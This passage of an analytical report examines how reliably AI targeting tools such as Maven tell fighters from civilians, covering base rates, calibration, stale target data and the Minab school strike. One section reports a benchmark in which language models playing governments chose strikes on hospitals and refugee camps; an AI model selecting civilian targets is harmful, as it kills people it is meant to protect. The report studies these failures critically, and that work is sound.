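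These descriptions come from Palantir's own engineers at a trade exhibition, and the article gives no error rates. The dangerous mistake for such a tool is to miss civilians who are present. A search that finds nothing shows only that the chosen data sets contain no record of civilians within the chosen distance.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on reducing civilian harm, has built similar tools. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, says the center developed a map layer for Maven that shows information about civilians, for use in planning and targeting. The center also built a prototype AI assistant, which cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon. The report gives no figure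 for how often the validated information was correct. It also says Army exercises generally lacked a realistic civilian population, so success in one is weak evidence that such a tool would work in a crowded city.

Retired officers and officials disagree about whether these tools would help in a large war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they are very useful in campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but not applicable to a war with China, where American forces might attack thousands of targets a day. He expects the most valuable targets there to be in deep bunkers, away from civilians, which implies a very high base rate of lawful targets. That is reasonable for an invasion fleet or a command bunker, but a campaign that strikes thousands of sites a day will soon reach places where the base rate is lower. An unnamed defence official told the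 magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk.

Reports of past civilian deaths can show where an army's picture of the population was wrong, but they are often disputed. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). It counted the deaths in Yemen without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, put the possible number at 258 or more. Local organisations can supply some of the missing information, but their reliability varies. During the Yemen campaign, the center advised Central Command on how to judge them as sources, according to the Department of War report. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, describes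 a similar gap in Britain and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

### The inspector general's 2026 review

In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The plan called for mapping civilian presence in real time before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command put some of this into practice during an operation called Poseidon Archer, when it brought analysts of the civilian environment into its targeting process.

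The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found in its 13 May review of the plan that the department had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline at the end of that September. Two senior officials had proposed in February to cut back or abolish parts of the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision as of April 2026, but by then the programme's steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. The center shrank from about 40 people to nine, according to its annual report. Central Command's own team fell from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays an investigation by The Intercept.

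Several of the findings bear directly on whether a commander can learn who is in an area:

- The department had issued policies on using knowledge of civilians in targeting and had given the Defense Intelligence Agency the job of producing the analysis. But the regional and other combatant commands' intelligence products still lacked it, and only three of the ten commands showed that they had even partly covered civilians in their operational plans.
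- The Joint Staff had not set common levels of certainty for positively identifying a target. It replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology, which is a fair reading of the wording. Even so, two commands can require different amounts of evidence before they treat the same person as identified.
- Users who tested a new database of civilian harm found it unusable, and the Army then stopped paying for its development.

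The database would have recorded harm after the event. It could have helped analysts identify which kinds of targets had repeatedly turned out to be civilian, but a commander could not have used it to learn who was in a building that morning. The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the day the review came out, the commander running the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

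The department accepted only part of the criticism. Elbridge Colby, its under secretary for policy, said the department was complying with the law because the center still had full-time staff, and he rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. The DoD Office of Inspector General considered this answer incomplete. Its investigators finished their work in September 2025, five months before the Iran war began, so the review cannot show that the cuts contributed to any particular strike there.

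Some of the work has since moved to software. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes the AI assistant as a way to speed up the work after the cuts. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports a defence official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. That could be true if the software finds civilians whom overworked analysts would miss, but no published test compares the software with the analysts. People also have to keep the assistant's information current and notice when the assistant is wrong.

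### What a usable answer looks like

A commander needs an estimated range for a particular place and time. For the invented city, intelligence staff might report that 40,000 to 55,000 people remain in the northern districts this week and that 800 to 1,500 of them are active fighters. The staff should say where both figures came from and when they last checked them. They should also identify which civilians the software is most likely to confuse with fighters and when streets and buildings are busiest.

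With the error rates used above, these ranges give a false discovery rate between 22% and 43%. The commander should plan on 43%, because an attack on a civilian cannot be undone if 22% turns out to be too low. Staff can then investigate a random sample of the names to check whether the share of civilians falls within the range.

Without such an estimate, the commander does not know whether the list resembles the 4% case or the 85% case, and the army has no good basis for attacking people because software picked them out of the general population. The army can still use the system to look for things that are military by nature, such as missile launchers, if it checks for civilians nearby. It can also limit the search to places where recent observation shows very few civilians.

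The army can also treat a name on the list as a lead that needs separate evidence. Suppose it checks all 2,780 people in the original example against an independent source that confirms 90% of real fighters but wrongly confirms 5% of civilians. That leaves 1,620 fighters and 49 civilians, so the share of civilians falls from 35% to 3%. The second check works so well because 65% of the people on the list are fighters, compared with 2% of the city's population, where the software started. But the two sources must be independent, because a second source that relies on the same phone records will tend to confirm the same mistakes.

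## How well the system tells targets from civilians

The calculations for the invented city assumed that the software marks 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. For a real system, testers have to measure these rates. They gather a labelled test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers, such as 500 images of missile launchers and 500 of civilian trucks, and run the software on it without giving it the answers. The results give the software's sensitivity to launchers and its false positive rate for trucks.

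Both results depend on how the tester chose the cases. Testing the software on images it trained on makes it look better than it is. A thousand frames from one video of a truck test it on little more than that truck. The civilian half of the test set needs to include vehicles that resemble launchers, such as fuel tankers and lorries carrying pipes, because a set full of family cars would not show whether the software mistakes tankers for launchers.

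### Why one accuracy figure is nearly useless

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that the software gets right. In a city with 2,000 fighters among 100,000 residents, a program that marked nobody as a fighter would be 98% accurate. Accuracy also counts missed targets and false alarms equally. On 1,000 test images of launchers and civilian trucks, a program that misses 100 launchers and marks no trucks is 90% accurate, and so is one that finds every launcher but wrongly marks 100 civilian trucks as targets.

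An average can also hide the conditions in which the software fails. These are invented results for a program that looks for launchers:

| Conditions | Launchers marked | Civilian trucks wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear sky | 380 of 400 (95%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Town, clear sky | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Town, smoke or cloud | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All cases | 445 of 500 (89%) | 24 of 500 (5%) |

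The program's overall accuracy is 92%, mostly because the tester took most of the images in the desert. A commander fighting in a smoky town needs the results in the third row, where the program marks nearly a third of civilian trucks as targets. The commander also needs results for the relevant type of target and sensor, because a program that recognises tanks in daylight video may do badly with trucks, or with infrared images, which show heat instead of colour.

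Small samples also make the measured error rates uncertain. With only 50 trucks in the third row, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Even if the program had marked none of the 50 trucks, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 6%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. A tester would therefore need about 3,750 civilian cases without a single error to demonstrate a rate of 0.08%, the level that would cut the civilian share of the invented city's list to 4%.

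### Maven's accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

The accuracy figures in Livingstone's account are of little use to a commander because the account does not separate missed targets from civilian objects mistaken for targets. Overlooking a tank and labeling a bus as a tank can both lower the score, but only the second mistake can lead to an attack on civilians.

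A commander also can't tell from these figures whether Maven was getting better or worse. Its first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 and, after a week of combat trials, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The 2024 figure may be lower because the images were harder, the objects were different or the definition of a correct answer was stricter.

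The 2024 figures are out of date because Maven has changed a lot since then. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven's performance as dramatically better, but its evidence covers only speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This comparison doesn't show how much of the output was correct.

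The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced Maven's image-recognition models. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the programme's successes improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but the wording leaves it unclear whether the models have reached that level. No accuracy figures from after 2024 appear to be public, so outsiders cannot say how reliable Maven was in the Iran war, though its users may have better data.

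### Recognising an object and inferring a status

All these figures are about recognising objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one answers most of the legal question. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that operators can check the sensor data themselves when software reports a tank. An image cannot show in the same way that a man belongs to an armed group.

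Wolf calls a sign "legally determinative" if it is the fact that makes someone a lawful target. For example, if the army may attack people who are transporting ammunition for the armed group, then transporting that ammunition is a legally determinative sign. If the software can detect this activity, the tester has to measure how often it mistakes something else for it. A proxy feature, such as a uniform, is only evidence that someone is a lawful target, so the tester must measure both how often the software detects the feature wrongly and how many civilians actually have it.

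Objects can require the same kind of inference. Software that recognises trucks almost perfectly may still provide no evidence about whether a particular truck is taking fuel to a brigade or to a hospital.

### How weak signs add up

Israel's system reportedly looked for signs such as frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In Wolf's example, ten weak signs together gave a 90% probability that a person belonged to the armed group. Other signs can lower the probability. If the armed group has almost no women, being female might cut it from 90% to 0.1%.

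Weak signs can add up to a high probability. Suppose each of ten signs is twice as common among fighters as among civilians. In the invented city, 2% of residents are fighters, so the odds that a randomly chosen resident is a fighter are 2 to 98. Each sign a resident shows doubles those odds. One sign raises the probability from 2% to only about 4%, but ten signs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 95%.

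This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, so that a civilian who shows one is no more likely to show another. That is doubtful in war, because a family that flees home may change its address, phones and chat groups at once. If the ten signs form five pairs, and the second sign in each pair adds no information, the odds rise by a factor of only 32 and the probability is about 40%.

Software can learn which signs tend to occur together, but it learns the pattern that existed when its data was collected, which may have been before civilians had to flee.

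### What counts as the right answer

Testing such a system requires people whose real status is certain. For a system that identifies tanks, the tester can film the army's own vehicles or captured ones. For one that identifies members of a secret organisation, the test labels usually come from intelligence analysts, who can be wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 people labelled as fighters are misidentified civilians, software that marks all 1,000 as fighters will appear to have perfect sensitivity, because the test measures how well the software agrees with the analysts.

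Known members may also differ from unknown ones. Analysts probably identified the careless members first, so the software learns how careless members behave. It may then miss careful members and mark civilians who behave like the careless ones.

*The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) repeats the claim in the disputed *+972* account that the Lavender system was 90% accurate "in general" and produced at least 37,000 recommendations in six weeks, but warns that such reports are difficult to verify. If the 90% means that nine in ten of the people marked were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. If it means something else, the number could be much higher or lower. Either way, someone had to decide who counted as a militant before calculating the figure.

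Testers can get better labels by giving a random sample of cases to investigators who have more evidence than the software used and cannot see its scores. Captured membership records can also help, but they may include people who have left the group. Neither method gives certainty, so the commander should ask how many cases the investigators could not resolve.

For some outputs, the commander has no right answer to check against when deciding. Pfaff's examples are a proposed plan and an assessment of what the enemy intends. Even the outcome may not show whether the output was right, since a failed plan can still have been the best one available. A good record at recognising vehicles is therefore weak evidence that the same system can work out why they are moving.

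### What a confidence score means

Many systems attach a score to each proposal. Suppose the man flagged in the city scores 0.94. If the model is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 people with that score are fighters. If it is not, 0.94 may mean only that the software ranks him above someone with 0.80.

The score can also measure something narrower than the commander thinks. A score of 0.94 next to the word "truck" is about whether the object is a truck, not whether the army may attack it.

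To test calibration, the tester groups proposals by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 proposals:

| Score | Proposals | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 65% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.60 | 55% |

This model is overconfident, most of all at the top, where a commander is likeliest to rely on it. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between score and result and gives each group a weight equal to its share of the proposals:

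0.4 × |0.94 − 0.75| + 0.3 × |0.80 − 0.65| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.136

On average, the scores are almost 14 percentage points too high. The tester can often correct this by relabelling the scores, so that 0.94 becomes 0.75.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. A program that gave every resident of the city a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2% of them are fighters, but its scores would not help a commander distinguish fighters from civilians.

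Calibration also depends on the population. Suppose the tester checked the scores on a set in which half the people were fighters, and 94% of the people who scored 0.94 were fighters. In the city, where only 2% of people are fighters, the same evidence would mean the man has about a 24% chance of being one.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90%, Livingstone reports. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

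Andersin explains that face recognition returns only a probability that two images show the same person, never a definite yes or no. Checking a claimed identity takes one comparison, but to identify an unknown person the software must compare his face with everyone in the database. If it wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000 and the database holds 10,000 wanted people, roughly one in ten civilians scanned will match somebody on the list, assuming the errors are independent.

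The wording on the screen can make a score easier to interpret. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares a warning that gives a 90% chance of an uprising with one that says unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second warning tells readers where the number came from and prompts them to ask whether the present case resembles the past ones. A target proposal could likewise state how many similar proposals investigators had checked and how many of those had been right.

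### Language models that choose targets

Software can correctly identify every hospital and still recommend bombing one. This matters for language models such as the one in Maven, which can rank targets and propose courses of action. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 choose targets.

Each model played 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each crisis, the model controlled six fictional nations, which took up to three actions in each of 14 turns. They chose from 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, and another five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations.

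| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

Each run allowed 252 actions, so civilian strikes were a small share of what any model did. But every model attacked some targets that the menu openly described as civilian, and how often they did so did not differ significantly by region. With only 30 runs per model, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only pair whose average civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount. Across all models, the average civilian harm that Drinkall assigned to each strike on a civilian or mixed-use site rose from 16.5 casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after one question might have missed this increase.

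Drinkall's benchmark shows that a model can choose a target it has every reason to recognise as civilian, and that models differ in how often they do so. A military that replaces Claude with another model would need to run such a test on the replacement. The benchmark does not provide a false positive rate for any military system. The models played national governments in a fictional war, whereas Maven's model supports a targeting staff that uses real intelligence. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial versions, which newer ones have since overtaken, and did not test Claude. The casualty values are also rough, because each is an average of three past attacks.

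AI companies' own safety tests do not show how well a system tells targets from civilians. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, says that the tests companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. It adds that tests in calm, controlled settings reveal little about how a model and its users will behave under time pressure.

### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception

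A system that passes a good test in one place can fail in another. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. If it was trained on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators cannot always tell that performance has dropped, because the software keeps producing labels and scores in the same format.

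Armies also have fewer training examples than most developers, because enemies hide their rarest and most valuable equipment. Developers can add simulated images, which works fairly well for tanks and aircraft because developers understand their shape and movement. Probasco and colleagues are much more doubtful about simulating human behaviour. Nobody has a reliable model of how a member of an armed group uses a phone, so simulated members would mostly reproduce the developers' assumptions.

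The enemy will also try to make the software fail. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no test data, and the front is an especially hard case because it has been under drone observation for years. He thinks automatic targeting works well in a large offensive against targets that are not camouflaged, and Livingstone suggests Iran's fixed military sites may be such a case.

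Camouflage mainly produces false negatives, but other tricks can lead to attacks on civilians. Fighters who learn that the software looks for frequent changes of phone can keep the same phone and drop off the list, while displaced civilians who had to change theirs remain on it. An armed group could also give its old phones to civilians or place a dummy launcher beside a house. Testers can prepare for some of this by asking a team to try to fool the software and reporting the results separately from those for ordinary conditions.

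### Whether software can do better than people

People would not necessarily make fewer mistakes. The analysts in the 2024 figures were wrong 16% of the time, and soldiers under fire are probably wrong more often. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it applies the same criteria to every image. It can also examine material that nobody would otherwise look at. A satellite company executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of his company's images. Some unseen images may show a military site, or show that a supposed one is now a school.

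Software might also help by saving time. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Civilians would be safer if analysts spent the saved time checking targets, but might not be if commanders used it to attack more targets.

A fair comparison would give the same cases to analysts working alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software, with realistic time limits. The testers would compare false positive rates at the same sensitivity, because otherwise a group could look careful by marking fewer targets. They would include civilians who are easy to mistake for fighters and take the correct answers from a source that none of the groups had used. If analysts using the software wrongly marked fewer civilians while finding as many real targets, and investigations after actual strikes showed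 the same, the case for the software would be strong.

No public study compares civilian deaths with and without the software. Shoker and Dorsey describe the evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor and contested, and they contrast claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That count is a reason to demand evidence, but it does not measure the software's effect, because nobody knows how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without it.

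Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose when American forces introduced AI into their targeting, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. But the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Looser rules could have increased the harm even if the AI had no effect.

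### What to ask for before using the system

The United States has begun to check image-recognition models more systematically. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) now has an accreditation scheme with common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, MeriTalk reports. In 2026 the agency invited companies to submit models to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accreditation can keep a bad model out of service, but a commander still needs to see the test results, because a model that passed on images of airfields may be poor at telling trucks apart in a town.

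Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that the whole arrangement works, including the data, the screens, the operators and the pace of work. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders also certify each unit that uses a system and repeat the assessment often. Both proposals rightly go beyond testing the model, because the commander relies on what the unit produces with it.

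For the program that looks for launchers, a usable answer might read as follows. Testers ran the current version on drone video of 600 launchers and 4,000 civilian trucks, filmed in towns like those in the area of operations. In clear weather, it marked 85% of the launchers and wrongly marked 0.5% of the trucks. In smoke, it marked 60% of the launchers and wrongly marked 4% of the trucks. Investigators who could not see the program's scores established what each vehicle was. Nobody has tested the program at night or against decoys.

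The commander can rely on the program more in clear weather than in smoke. At night, the commander should treat its marks only as places to look. If the program's scores have not passed a calibration test, staff can use them to decide what to check first but should not read them as probabilities. If nobody has measured how often the program marks civilian vehicles, every proposal needs independent confirmation.

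The limits should be stricter when software infers that a person belongs to an armed group, because the test labels are less reliable and an operator cannot check membership by looking at an image. Without a credible false positive rate for civilians in that area, a high score is a reason to investigate the person, and the army needs separate evidence of the person's role before attacking. If it cannot get that evidence in time, the doubt remains, and under the treaty rule the commander must treat the person as a civilian.

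## How old the data are and when they must be updated

Software that passes every accuracy test can still propose a school as a target if its data were collected when the building was a barracks. A commander therefore needs to know the age of the observation that put the site or person on file, the age of the model's training data, and the model version in use.

Suppose a satellite photographed army lorries outside a warehouse in 2016, and an analyst recorded the building as an ammunition store. If a bakery has since moved in, a better model using the same file will still identify the building as an ammunition store, so someone has to look at the warehouse again to correct the error.

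A recent observation does not help if the training data are old. A model that learned in 2022 to associate an armed group with white pick-up trucks will misread a photograph taken this morning if the group has switched to vans and aid workers now drive the pick-ups. The text used to train a language model also ends at a certain date, so when the model summarises intelligence about a town, it may fill a gap with something that was true only before that date. Developers can retrain a model on newer data, but until they do, testers should check it on recent cases from the area.

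Error rates and calibration results apply only to the model version that was tested. If a supplier installs a new version overnight, last month's results no longer apply to the system in use.

### Entry dates and copied records

Many databases show when somebody last edited an entry, which can be years after anyone last looked at the site. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a street in the warehouse's file in January 2026, or a technician moves the database to a new system, the entry gets a new date. An officer who sorts the list by date will find the warehouse among the newest entries, although the photograph is from 2016. Each record needs separate dates for the observation, the analyst's assessment and the last edit, and the software should calculate the record's age from the observation.

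Copying can make one old observation look like several. Suppose an ally imports the warehouse's file into its own database, and a planner copies it into a briefing. An officer who checks the targeting system, the ally's database and the briefing will find that all three agree. But all three rely on the same photograph, so their agreement adds no evidence.

Two old observations cannot show what a building is used for now, even if they were made separately and agree. A photograph and an informant's report, both from 2016, are good evidence that the warehouse held ammunition in 2016. If the bakery moved in three years later, both are out of date. The officer needs a source that is recent as well as independent to confirm what the building is now.

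### How quickly records become wrong

Suppose every record in a target database was correct when an analyst made it, but 2% of the sites change use each year. After one year, 98% of the records are still correct. After ten years, about 82% (0.98¹⁰) are, so a list of 1,000 ten-year-old records would include more than 180 that are wrong.

If a share c of sites changes use each year, the share of wrong records after t years is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ. To keep it near 1% when c is 2%, analysts have to check each site about every six months. The required interval shrinks quickly when sites change faster:

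| Sites that change use each year | Records wrong after ten years | Interval that keeps errors near 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | about six months |
| 10% | 65% | about five weeks |
| 50% | over 99% | about five days |

This calculation assumes that sites change at a steady rate and never change back, and that every check finds every change. Commanders cannot safely assume a steady rate in war, because armies leave bases they expect the enemy to bomb, and displaced families move into empty public buildings. A site that has changed may also still be military, for example if a barracks has become a depot.

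An army can estimate how quickly its own records go out of date by re-examining a random sample of old ones. If 50 of 500 five-year-old records turn out to be wrong, sites have been changing at about 2% a year. The sample should come from the area of the planned campaign, because a rate measured in a quiet province is a poor estimate of the rate in a city at war.

These intervals suit buildings, which stay in place while their use changes. A missile launcher remains a launcher for years, but at 60 kilometres an hour it travels ten kilometres in ten minutes. A weapon aimed at its old coordinates will hit whatever is there now. A vehicle's location therefore needs updating far more often than its identification, up to the moment of the attack.

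A person's role and location can both change. A man the system flagged may since have left the armed group, surrendered or given his phone to his brother. Timing also matters legally. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians who take part in the fighting lose their protection only "for such time" as they do so. Evidence that a civilian carried ammunition to fighters yesterday may not justify attacking him today. Membership of an armed group usually lasts longer than a single act, though lawyers disagree about how to tell when it has ended.

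### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

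Counts of the dead from the Minab school strike differ. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. In April, Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) put the toll at at least 165 schoolgirls, which is more than the number of children in the later counts. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an Iranian state broadcaster's report, gives 168, including 123 children. Apart from the April figure, the sources largely agree on the number of children and differ mainly on the number of adults.

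The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Los Angeles Times reports that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Lawyers for the victims' families told a Tehran court that the school had been open since September 2015 and had 403 pupils when it was attacked, according to the Tehran Times article *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The court heard only the families' side because the American defendants did not appear.

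American targeting data still classified the site as military. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Völkerrechtsblog, Central Command took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Checking the site every six months from the end of 2017 would have given about 16 chances to correct the record before the strike.

At least one analyst noticed the changes. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst had logged remarks about them as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database that targeting staff used. More frequent checks would not have fixed this, because the information already existed but had not reached that database.

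The age of the imagery is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, because commercial images from 2018 did. The officials' images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed. Newer images would solve the first problem but not necessarily the other two.

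Before a strike, officers are expected to check out-of-date Defense Intelligence Agency data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to the *New York Times* report that Völkerrechtsblog summarises. Either nobody did this for the school, or the check missed changes that were visible from space. The command's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site. Their review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years, and officials do not know whether it would have caught the mistake.

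### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Völkerrechtsblog reports that the Pentagon's early internal findings attributed the incident to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime" and not to the technology. The site's label certainly began as a human mistake, because the school was on file as a military site long before the war. No public evidence shows that software analyzed the school and misidentified it as a base.

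The later question is whether AI helped the old mistake go undetected. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school based on its old file, and that some Central Command staff had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

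If the officials are right, analysts may have thought the software was checking the age of the data, while the company thought this was the government's job. That would be a serious failure even if every part of Maven worked as designed. But the officials spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not published a finding on the matter, so the report that AI contributed is credible but unconfirmed.

The Los Angeles Times cites a person familiar with the work as saying that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The person said it had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many it had missed. Commanders who use Maven will now find it harder to argue that such a check is not feasible.

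As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its final report, although officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the attack. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it, The Straits Times reports. The 30 days would start only once the investigation was complete, and in October the Pentagon still called it ongoing.

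### The legal assessment of the strike

The legal question is whether checking the site was feasible. Völkerrechtsblog cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified the building as a school using only open sources. If reporters could do this, an army with its own satellites and analysts should have been able to as well.

Checking recent imagery of every site seems feasible, even though the planners had more than 1,000 sites to prepare and the reporters knew which building to examine. If a first look took ten minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for ten analysts. Some sites would need much longer, but a building with a football pitch and play markings would probably not have been among the hardest. The United States also chose when to begin the war, so it could have made time for these checks.

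In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The mission considered the United States reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update the intelligence and verify the target, because it had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object."

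"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so their conclusions about what the planners knew probably rest on inference. The finding that planners failed to verify the target has stronger support, because the changes to the site had been visible for years.

Reuters also reported that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead described an outdated classification of the building. Both accounts could be true, but they would call for different checks, because a commander's reported location can go out of date within hours, while the building had been a school for years.

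Iran has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike, according to Sputnik. If the courts agree to hear these cases, they may bring out more evidence about what the planners had on file.

### Rules for keeping target data current

The law sets no maximum age for target data. It requires whatever checks are feasible, so armies have to write their own rules. The simplest rule is an expiry date. A building's record might expire six months after the last observation in peacetime and a few weeks after it in war. The record would stay in the database, but the software could not propose the site until someone had looked at it again. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 sites twice a year would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the annual work of two analysts. The actual total would be higher, because some sites need more than a quick look at an image.

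Expiry dates reduce the number of wrong records but do not eliminate them. With the 2% rate of change, a list of 1,000 sites that analysts last checked six months ago still contains about ten wrong records. If a fresh look shortly before the strike detects 90% of changes, it will miss about one of the ten. On a list of the same size with ten-year-old records, it would miss about 18, so it is a poor substitute for regular checks.

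The person who rechecks a site should compare the new image with the one used for the original record and look for changes such as new walls, entrances or playgrounds. Software can highlight the differences. But an image from above may not show that a clinic has opened on the ground floor of an office block, and cloud can hide a site for days. In those cases, the army needs another recent source, such as local records or a person who has seen the building.

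New information sometimes arrives after a strike is approved. Article 57(2)(b) requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. An army can comply only if the correction reaches the people who are about to fire. The software should therefore link every copy of a record to the original, so that when an analyst suspends the original, every strike that depends on it stops.

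When a record has expired, the system can warn the officer or block the proposal until someone enters a new observation. Officers can click past a warning, and those who see the same one on hundreds of proposals will probably stop reading it. With a block, an enemy unit might escape while staff wait for an image. An army could let a senior officer override the block when troops are under fire, if the officer records the reason and what other evidence supports the attack. If officers override half of all blocks, either the expiry dates are unrealistic or the officers are ignoring them.

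Finally, each record should belong to a named office with the power to suspend it and a duty to answer every remark about it within a fixed time, such as two days. At Minab, the known facts were spread across several organisations. One agency supplied the targeting data, another provided imagery, an analyst's remarks were in a separate tool, and Palantir ran the software without accepting responsibility for what went into it. If a named office had owned the record, the analyst would have known whom to tell in 2019, and that office would have had to make a decision about the remarks even if the two systems stayed unconnected.

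### Legal review under Article 36

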